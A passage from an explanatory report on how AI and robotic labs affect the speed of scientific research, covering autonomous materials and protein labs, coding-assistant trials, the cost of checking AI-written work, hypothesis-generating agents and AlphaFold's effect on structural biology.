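The other objection was that the materials might not be new. The calculations assume that every atom has a fixed place in the crystal, but in real samples some atoms swap places at random. The A-Lab counted a partly disordered version of its target as a success. A compound can therefore look new in a database of calculated structures when chemists already know its disordered form.

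In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues concede that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science", and they have replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title. They also removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The lab's conclusion held up for 36 compounds, but the results for the other four were inconclusive because their patterns also fitted known materials well. This lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%.

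The robots made most of the compounds the paper said they made, at about two a day. But this count doesn't show how many materials the lab discovered, and the 36 successes were often impure. The lab's ability to learn from failure also contributed less than the word "autonomous" might suggest. Recipes based on the literature were enough for 30 of the 36 compounds, and only six needed the algorithm that proposes new recipes after a failure.

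### GPT-5 and cheaper proteins

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Ginkgo let GPT-5 choose the experiments in a robotic laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-open cells instead of in living ones. GPT-5 designed plates of mixtures, and a program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots made the rest and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

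The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives figures of 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates, which Smith and colleagues say cover the whole project. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 baseline from a 2025 study by Olsen and colleagues at another laboratory.

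It is hard to tell how much of this was GPT-5's doing. Multiplying the cost per gram by the yield gives the cost of a litre of each mixture:

| | Olsen and colleagues | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cell extract and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| All other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Total per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

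More than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, but Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 chose only the other ingredients, which became cheaper and probably helped to raise the yield.

The yield may also have risen for reasons unrelated to GPT-5's choices. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the staff had improved the cell extract, switched to a different DNA template, and given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper. These changes came at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The staff also did not run a conventional optimiser with the same robots and number of plates for comparison. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly of Ginkgo attributes the result to running around the clock and sharing data across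 a hundred parallel hypotheses, not to the model being smarter than scientists. Ginkgo sells automation, so Kelly has a reason to emphasise the robots.

People also did a lot of the laboratory work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. They also tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The mixture behind that figure yielded only 0.29 grams per litre in the robots' plates, about a tenth as much as in the tubes, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the plates. The robots therefore searched under conditions quite unlike those of the final test. The recipe also may not suit other products. When Smith and colleagues used another of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they could detect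 only nine.

### Connecting agents to instruments

Ginkgo had built its machines to work together, but ordinary laboratories use instruments from many manufacturers, each with its own software. Connecting them can take weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Anthropic had begun developing the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in the US.

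Under the standard, each instrument gets a driver, a small program that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature". The driver also describes in ordinary language what the instrument can do, which settings an agent may change and which safety limits apply. An agent can read this description and operate an instrument it has never used before. When a task is long or has to run faster than an LLM can reason, the agent writes a script that controls the instruments without the LLM.

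Most of the reported time savings are in preparing experiments. One microscope set-up at Janelia needed seven programs from different vendors. Adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarises accounts from laboratories that tried it. Arco Bast, a scientist at Janelia, says in Buntz's *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (2026) that connecting the devices for a complicated experiment used to take weeks.

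At Carnegie Mellon University, connecting a pipetting machine, a robotic arm and a plate reader took about eight hours instead of several weeks. The researchers then measured how a substance's effect changes with its dose, and Anthropic reports that such experiments ran about three times faster than before. When the first plate in one experiment gave a poor result because the doses were too high, the AI agent discarded it and repeated the test with lower doses without asking anyone. The researchers also deliberately created six faults, such as a missing plate and an unreachable device, and the system caught all six before anything moved.

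The most detailed numbers come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. Its lasers have to hold a very precise frequency, and a specialist had tuned the controls to a remaining error of 15.7 millivolts. An agent ran 363 experiments in 16 hours without supervision and reduced the error to 1.55 millivolts. In a separate project, agents rewrote a script that brings a laser back to the right frequency after a disturbance. The original script, which four people had spent months on, succeeded 58% of the time, while the new one succeeded in 695 of 700 tests. This kind of work suits agents unusually well because each test takes seconds or minutes, uses up no samples and produces a clear number.

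Even so, some of QuEra's experiments were paused all night because the agent was waiting for a person to approve an action it considered slightly risky. The agent also couldn't diagnose faults in the physical equipment. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had a similar problem when bubbles in a protein solution spoiled the measurements. Claude kept retrying in the same well, which made more bubbles, until someone explained the cause. It then avoided the mistake for the rest of the run.

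### Can an LLM teach people laboratory skills?

An LLM without robots can still tell a person what to do in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public randomised trial of this. They assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, from June to August 2025, to complete a series of biology tasks without human help.

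Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results fit anything from a three-quarters cut in the chance of success with LLMs to a 2.6-fold increase. People with LLMs did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was 68.8% with LLMs against 55.3% without. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a model they chose afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

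The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may teach better. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and might use an LLM for advice on what to try next.

### What is hard to automate?

The novices may have struggled partly because they lacked tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can often see that cells look unhealthy or feel that a pipette tip is loose. An LLM trained on text and images has had little chance to learn this. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, people with a little practice could steer a robot dog to gently nudge a beach ball back to its base. Claude struggled to match their constant small corrections.

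Samples that vary are difficult for robots too. Liquids are fairly easy to automate because a machine can dispense most of them in the same way. Powders differ in density, hardness and how they flow, so the A-Lab needed special equipment for them. Eleven of the A-Lab's 17 failed targets involved slow reactions, which chemists often fix by regrinding and reheating the product. The lab's algorithm could not include this step, so people did it by hand and made two more of the compounds. Animals and fresh tissue are harder still. Mice differ from one another, they move, and someone has to look after their welfare.

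Some instruments cannot connect to a computer. Early on, the A-Lab's researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Anthropic's standard doesn't work with such instruments unless the manufacturer adds a programming interface.

Robotic equipment is more economical for laboratories that repeat one kind of experiment many times. If a robotic system costs $1 million and lasts five years, it adds $2 to the cost of each experiment when the laboratory runs 100,000 a year. At 1,000 a year, it adds $200, and a technician may well be cheaper. Once the machines are busy, materials become the main expense. Kelly says automation can shift a laboratory's costs from 95% overheads, such as staff and space, to 90% chemicals and other materials.

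Anthropic also has a biology laboratory in the San Francisco area. The company wants Claude to direct experiments there, as Boero (2026) reports in *Anthropic a désormais un laboratoire secret de biologie*. For now, human scientists do all the laboratory work, according to a company statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out will take experiments.

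### When the experiment sets the pace

Faster robots don't shorten the time cells need to grow or reactions need to finish. Suppose each round of an experiment takes four hours of preparation, then an incubation that needs no attention, then four hours of measuring and planning the next round. A robot that works around the clock has three times the working hours of a biologist who works from 9 to 5 every day.

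With a 20-hour incubation, the biologist prepares the first round on Monday morning and measures it on Tuesday morning. The second round starts on Tuesday at 1 pm and is ready to measure on Wednesday at 1 pm. Measuring it takes the rest of Wednesday, so the third round starts on Thursday at 9 am. The biologist therefore completes two rounds in 72 hours, or one every 36 hours. The robot needs 28 hours per round (4 for preparation, 20 for incubation and 4 for measurement), so it is only 1.3 times as fast.

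| Incubation | Hours per round, biologist | Hours per round, robot | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20 hours | 36 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 7 days | 192 | 176 | 1.1 |

The robot can start other batches while it waits. Each batch takes eight hours of handling, so the robot can handle three a day and the biologist one, as long as the incubator has room. The robot's work therefore goes three times as fast if the experiments don't depend on each other, but only 1.3 times as fast if each round depends on the results of the last, because each result still takes 28 hours.

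Each incubation in the GPT-5 project took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six incubations of 20 hours add up to only five days, but the project took six months. Most of that time must have gone into other work, such as handling as many as 146 plates in one round, improving the solutions and buying new ingredients. By contrast, StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that finished a whole search in less time than one of those incubations.

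Tests are usually slower in drug research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind 15 targets. Specialised models had already cut the design work from months to days or weeks, and Claude can do much of what remains, but testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately and at almost no cost. Each biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may only partly answer the question.

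AI can shorten waits that are longer than necessary. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a machine that copies DNA and stops it at the right moment instead of after a fixed number of cycles. But waiting less can also mean missing a result. The A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and Szymanski and colleagues think longer heating could have produced purer samples and some of the compounds it failed to make.

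## How does AI speed up reading, coding and analysis?

Cells and crystals can take a long time to grow, but a script that analyses an experiment often runs in seconds. People spend most of the time in this part of research reading, writing and thinking, and LLMs can do some of each. How much time they save depends largely on how long it takes to find out whether their work is right.

### From a request to a result

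Suppose an ecologist has 30 years of fish measurements from 40 lakes and asks an agent whether the fish have shrunk as the water warmed. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It turns the question into search terms, queries a database of papers and keeps the abstracts that look relevant.
2. It reads those papers and enters each reported effect in a table, along with the sentence that supports it.
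3. It writes a script that loads the lake data and estimates how fish length changes with temperature.
4. It runs the script, which stops with an error because some entries contain the letters "cm". After a correction the script runs, but a plot shows perch 300 centimetres long.
5. It finds that one lake's records are in millimetres, converts them, runs everything again and writes a summary.

These steps follow a simple loop, which *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes as thinking, acting and observing. The LLM works out what information is missing, calls a tool such as a database search, and uses the output to plan the next step. The physicist Alimena (2026), in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, contrasts this with an assistant that only proposes code. The ecologist would have to run the assistant's script and paste the error message back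 into the chat, whereas an agent can open the files, run the commands and change its own work.

Without limits, the loop can also do a lot of unnecessary computing. *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research* (Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño, 2026) used AI-written code to sort papers into topics and measured how long it ran under different instructions. Asking for environmentally friendly code had no reliable effect, but explicit limits and decision rules cut running time and emissions substantially while producing practically the same topics.

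### Why coding gains come first

A computer can test code within seconds, usually without human help. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of writing a correct script on each attempt, and the automatic tests take a minute. If the attempts are independent, five attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing at least one correct script, and the agent can write and test all five in minutes. A biologist whose hypotheses each have a 30% chance of being right would need five experiments for the same odds, which could take months.

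The tests have to be good, though. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the tests pass 5% of wrong scripts, then 3.5% of attempts (0.7 × 0.05) are wrong but pass. About 10% of accepted scripts are therefore wrong (0.035/0.335).

Scientific code often contains mistakes that no standard test detects. If the fish in all 40 lakes had been measured in millimetres, the script would have run without errors and the plot would have had the right shape, but every effect would have been ten times too large. Alimena warns that tests written by an AI can be wrong for the same reason as the code they check. It is safer to compare the output with that of a trusted older program, or to run the script on a case with a known answer. For example, the ecologist could invent data for a lake where fish shrink by exactly 1 centimetre per degree and see whether the script finds that result.

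### Trials with professional programmers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest controlled evidence, from experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines while a developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a package of code changes that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

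Many developers with access didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks, and two more emails raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on actual users. For example, if 40% of a group use the tool, the whole group completes 10% more tasks, and non-users gain nothing, then the users must have completed 25% more. The scaling also magnifies the noise: the standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 6% to 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that the results vary across the three experiments. Less experienced developers gained more.

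The research organisation METR (2026) reports that in a trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a range from 2% to 39%. The trial included only 16 developers, who worked on their own projects and already knew them well. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. He suspects that people need a lot of practice before these tools save them much time.

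The tools have changed a lot since then, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

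METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour instead of $150 probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

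A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 90 of 200 hours, or 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI didn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

Some developers also could not say how long a single task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy or ran several agents at once. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how large it is.

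People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a May 2026 survey reported a median speed-up of 3 times and said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). Speed could increase more than value if people use AI partly for work that wasn't worth doing before. But respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were slower with AI but thought they were faster. METR staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

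None of these trials involved scientists analysing data. A researcher writing a short script with an unfamiliar library is probably more like Copilot's less experienced users than like an expert working on a familiar project.

### More code, less understanding

Scientists have to defend their analyses as well as finish them. In *More Code, Less Understanding* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues measured how much code people completed and how well they understood it. The 69 participants, who were students, researchers and professional developers, each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with AI tools and one without, in random order. Typical tasks were adding features to the game Snake or writing a program that manages a list of gifts. After each task, an LLM wrote questions about the participant's own code, such as where it performed a certain step. The researchers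 removed trivial questions and graded the answers. Participants could look at their code while answering but could not use AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness, out of 100 | 35 | 84 |
| Median time | 63 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Median share of questions answered correctly | 100% | 87.5% |

There is strong evidence that AI made work more complete, by 43 points on average (range 36 to 50) after adjusting for the task and the person. The time saving is less certain because it disappeared when Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked only at the first session, where practice from an earlier task could not affect the result. AI also reduced understanding, though by less than it appears from the medians, lowering the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points on average.

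The task where AI raised completeness the most also had the largest drop in correct answers to the questions. In this task, master's students wrote a set of tests for a program. Those with AI had a median completeness of 100, against 42.5 for those without, but they answered only 55% of the questions correctly on average, against 93%. Only 12 students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable. The researchers also chose familiar kinds of program that LLMs handle well, so the gain in completeness might be much smaller for an unusual scientific method.

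Poorly understood code can take longer to change later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students at two US colleges. Agent users got more done at first but understood their code less, which made it harder to extend. On average, they wrote half as many prompts as chatbot users for the first task (5.8), but more for the extension (6.8 versus 4.7). Scientists often have to change their code, for example when a reviewer asks for another control variable, so they may face this extra work within weeks.

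### Literature and data analysis

When an LLM leaves out an important paper, no error message appears. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 to screen the titles and abstracts of 410 preprints for a survey of research on AI's energy use. The model kept 310, and the researchers then read a random 50 of those to check that they belonged.

Reading a sample of 50 papers that the model kept is a quick but weak check. Even if all 50 are relevant, as many as 6% of the papers it kept could be irrelevant, because at that rate a sample of 50 would still include no irrelevant papers about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The check also cannot find relevant papers among the 100 that the model rejected.

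Wrongly rejected papers are the harder problem in a systematic review, which is meant to include every relevant study. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and a model keeps 95 of the relevant ones and 245 irrelevant ones. At two abstracts a minute, a researcher needs less than three hours to read what is left, instead of 42 hours for the full set, but the model has missed five relevant papers. Its 95% accuracy is a useless measure here, because a model that rejected every abstract would be 98% accurate.

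The five missing studies are among 4,660 rejected abstracts. If the researcher reads a random 300 of those, which takes another two and a half hours, they have a 72% chance of finding none of the five. If the model missed the five at random, the review's average result will hardly change. But if it tends to miss studies that found no effect, perhaps because their abstracts use different words, the review will be biased in the same way as a dataset with uneven machine labels.

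The claims an agent extracts are easier to check than its searches, provided it gives its sources. If each number in the ecologist's table comes with the sentence that supports it, a person can confirm an entry in seconds. But an accurate sentence may still leave out a condition stated elsewhere in the paper, such as that the effect held only in shallow lakes.

Mistakes in data analysis can be just as hard to notice. In the test of LLM agents on survey data, the researchers caught the estimate with the wrong sign only because they had correctly prepared data to compare it with. A scientist with a new dataset has no such data, and has to repeat part of the analysis independently to check the result.

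In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) warn fellow astronomers that current models may waste more time than they save on some tasks, and that recognising those tasks takes practice. A 2023 experiment they cite found that people did markedly worse with AI on tasks just beyond its abilities, and that most could not tell which tasks those were.

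### How Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

Some agent systems also suggest what to test. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), is a team of agents built on the LLM Gemini. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language. One agent generates hypotheses from the literature, and another criticises them with the help of web searches. In tests, these searches prevented ideas that seemed new but were implausible. A third agent compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate, and a fourth refines the best ones for the next round.

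The comparisons produce Elo ratings, which come from chess. A hypothesis gains more points for beating a strong rival than a weak one, and a lead of 200 points means it should win about three comparisons in four. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time. But an LLM also judges the comparisons, so the ratings may have risen partly because the later hypotheses were more persuasive to an LLM.

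Human experts saw less of a difference. For 11 biomedical problems, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary LLMs from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

### Antibiotic resistance, liver scarring and blindness

The best-known test of Co-Scientist was about how bacteria exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own virus-like shells and travel to other cells. A research group wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could appear in different species. Co-Scientist proposed that cf-PICIs combine with the tails of various viruses, which would let them enter a wider range of bacteria.

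The group had already found this answer in its own experiments but had not yet published it, so Co-Scientist could not have copied the finished result from a paper. But the researchers chose the question and knew it had an interesting answer. In the four-stage model, they supplied the question and the testing, and Co-Scientist supplied the idea. Co-Scientist saved them no laboratory time because they had already done the experiments. A group that didn't know the answer would still have had to test the idea.

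The liver study is more useful because the experiments came after the AI's proposals. Liver fibrosis is scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist suggested that changes in how cells regulate their genes might cause the scarring. According to the author manuscript of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, experts selected three of its top-ranked ideas, and the system named a drug for each. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, added two drugs that were prominent in the fibrosis literature. Peltz's team tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of the AI's three drugs reduced fibrosis, and neither of Peltz's did.

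With so few drugs, this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If exactly two of five drugs work, a random choice of three will include both 30% of the time. Peltz is also a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper.

The most promising of the drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. Google DeepMind writes that it blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* specifies that the 91% refers to changes in how DNA is packed inside cells, not to the amount of scar tissue. The team tested 25 drugs in all, on tiny liver-like tissues grown in the laboratory, and three drugs already known to act against fibrosis also worked. Researchers don't yet know whether vorinostat helps people with liver fibrosis.

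Robin, an AI tool from the non-profit FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Robin suggested a process in retinal cells that a drug might influence, and a drug that nobody had proposed for this disease. Researchers tested the suggestion on cells. Robin also proposed follow-up studies of how the treatment works, which pointed to possible new drug targets. Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin can analyse data from certain kinds of experiment, so it helps after the test as well as before it. The drug still needs further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

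Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both groups present only biological results, and that most of the hypotheses simply propose that a given drug will work for a given disease. Such hypotheses suit an LLM because the relevant facts are scattered across thousands of papers and a lab can test each suggestion in the same way. Both systems ran on models from early 2025, so newer versions may well do better.

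### When checking costs more than it saves

Whether an AI tool saves time overall depends on three quantities:

net saving = time saved − checking time − expected cost of missed errors

The last term is p × L, where L is the time it takes to fix a missed error and p is how much using AI raises the probability of one. Only the increase counts, because researchers also miss errors when they work by hand.

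Suppose the ecologist would need 5 hours to write the analysis script but only half an hour to instruct an agent to do it, saving 4.5 hours. A serious mistake would be discovered only after publication, and correcting the paper would take 80 hours. Such mistakes occur in 1% of the ecologist's own scripts and 21% of the agent's unchecked scripts.

| Check | Checking time | Mistakes left | Expected cost of missed errors | Net saving |
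|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 21% | 0.20 × 80 = 16 hours | −11.5 hours |
| Read through the code | 1.5 hours | 6% | 0.05 × 80 = 4 hours | −1 hour |
| Also test it on invented lakes | 2.5 hours | 2% | 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 hours | +1.2 hours |

If the ecologist checks the AI-written script only by reading it through, the script is ready three hours sooner than if it were written by hand, and usually nothing goes wrong. This approach still loses an hour on average, because the rare mistakes waste so many hours. Adding an hour of testing turns the loss into a gain. If the script only makes a plot for a group meeting, where a mistake wastes one hour, the best choice is not to check at all, which saves 4.3 hours.

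The trials of coding tools counted or timed tasks, so we can learn little from them about the time lost later to problems in the code. People may also misjudge this loss, since they notice the hours saved today but may never connect a problem next year with a script they barely read. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers, who reported a shift from creating code to verifying it.

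The formula doesn't cover work that nobody would have done by hand. Alimena points out that when coding takes less effort, researchers can try ambitious ideas they would otherwise have dropped. If the ecologist would never have spent 5 hours on a speculative analysis, the agent has saved no time, but the half hour may still be well spent. Someone also has to check the extra result.

The person who checks AI-assisted work is often not the person who saved time by using AI. *GenAI as a coding partner* found that in open-source projects, most of the extra output after Copilot's introduction came from occasional contributors, and the new code needed more rework. Experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code as a result. If an ecologist's student saves two hours by using an agent, but the ecologist then spends three more hours checking the work, the group loses an hour overall.

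## What happened to biology after AI predicted protein structures?

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, offers a longer record of AI's effects than trials of coding tools. Those trials follow programmers for hours or months, which is too short to see how a whole field changes once AI can do one of its main tasks. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 along with free predictions for about 365,000 proteins. A year later, the collection covered more than 200 million, nearly every known protein.

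Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, explain that protein structure prediction is a good case to study because the change was sudden and few biologists expected it. In a contest that began in 1994, teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which the judges regard as about as accurate as an experiment.

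AlphaFold 2 also has a single, unusually clear task, predicting protein structures, whereas an LLM may help a biologist a little with dozens of tasks, most of which leave no record. Journals require authors to deposit every experimental structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so economists can count the experiments before and after 2021.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA. The shape is much harder to work out, because even a chain of 100 can fold in more ways than a computer could ever try.

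AlphaFold 2 gets most of its information from evolution, as *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes. It starts by lining up related proteins from many species. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes the 12th larger, the protein may stop working unless the 80th becomes smaller. The two therefore tend to change together across species, which suggests that they are neighbours in the folded protein even though they are far apart on the chain. A neural network combines many such clues and refines its estimate of distances and directions until it has a complete structure. It can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, because there are fewer clues.

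The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the computing for AlphaFold 2's training would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, less than determining a single structure experimentally. But Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which would have cost $17 billion at $100,000 each. Other people had already paid for this data, as they had for the data used to train AI weather models.

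AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Above 90, the position is usually accurate in detail. Between 70 and 90, the backbone of the chain is reliable. Stretches that score below 50 often have no fixed shape. A protein can have a high average score even when one region scores poorly. If 360 amino acids score 92 and 40 score 35, the average is 86, but a biologist studying those 40 learns very little about them from the prediction.

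### What the predictions leave out

Even predictions with high confidence scores can be inaccurate. Berkeley Lab reports that the most confident predictions had about twice the error of high-quality experimental structures. About 10% of these predictions had errors large enough to make the affected parts unusable for detailed work such as drug discovery.

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 typically predicts only one shape. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that its predictions of alternative shapes are often inaccurate, low-confidence or missing. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for drugs, metal ions or other molecules attached to the protein. A chemist who wants to improve a drug needs to see how it fits in the protein, and a prediction of the empty protein may have the wrong shape where the drug binds. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together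 with other molecules, but most studies of how biology changed are about AlphaFold 2.

According to RPI (2026), many prediction tools do poorly with amino acids that can gain or lose a proton, and they sometimes predict impossible structures. A researcher there recommends checking predictions with simulations of how the atoms move. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) instead use experimental data to guide AlphaFold, so that it can model a protein's movements.

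### Experiments continued at the same rate

Biologists kept depositing protein structures in the Protein Data Bank at the same rate or slightly faster after July 2021, which suggests that AI predictions did not replace experiments. Hill and Stein found this in the records of 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-identical batches, coronavirus proteins and molecules other than proteins. Biologists also published as many papers about the structures as before, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

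More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold 2's release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. They also didn't clearly shift to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they studied fell by only one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten points between proteins.

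AI predictions did change how researchers solved the structures. About three-quarters of the structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers work out a protein's structure from the pattern its crystals produce when they scatter X-rays. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, so they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits the data, a method called molecular replacement. As a rule of thumb, at least 30% of the two proteins' amino acids should match, so researchers studying an unusual protein often had nothing to start from.

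AlphaFold 2 provided a starting structure for molecular replacement when a protein had no similar known relative. Before its release, just under half of the X-ray structures with no known relative used molecular replacement. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points. The share using the method had been about 40 points higher among proteins with a sufficiently similar relative than among the others, but by early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. By then, among structures with a named starting model, more than half of those without a close relative used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with a close relative. The timing of the change and its concentration among proteins without close relatives make it hard to think of a cause other than AlphaFold 2.

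This probably saves time, but how much is uncertain. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is critical of AI companies, cites a further finding by Hill and Stein that structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. If they work the same hours and solve as many structures as before, each structure takes about 15% less of their time. That gain is useful but small for a tool that can predict a structure without any experiment.

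### A comparison of two groups of proteins

Biologists who don't solve structures themselves may have gained more. A group studying fertilisation in zebrafish knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. The prediction led the group to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and their experiments confirmed it.

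To find out whether such cases are common, Hill and Stein used Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts link papers to the proteins they are about. They left out papers that report a structure and followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% already had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2, so a prediction added little new information. The other 92% had no experimental structure but gained a predicted one. Hill and Stein compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

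Suppose the numbers of papers per year were as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved proteins | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Unsolved proteins | 100 | 96 | −4% |

After AlphaFold 2, there were 20% more papers about unsolved proteins than expected, even though their number fell. Papers about solved proteins fell by 20%, so something other than AlphaFold 2 must have reduced both. If papers about unsolved proteins had also fallen by 20%, there would have been 80, but there were 96.

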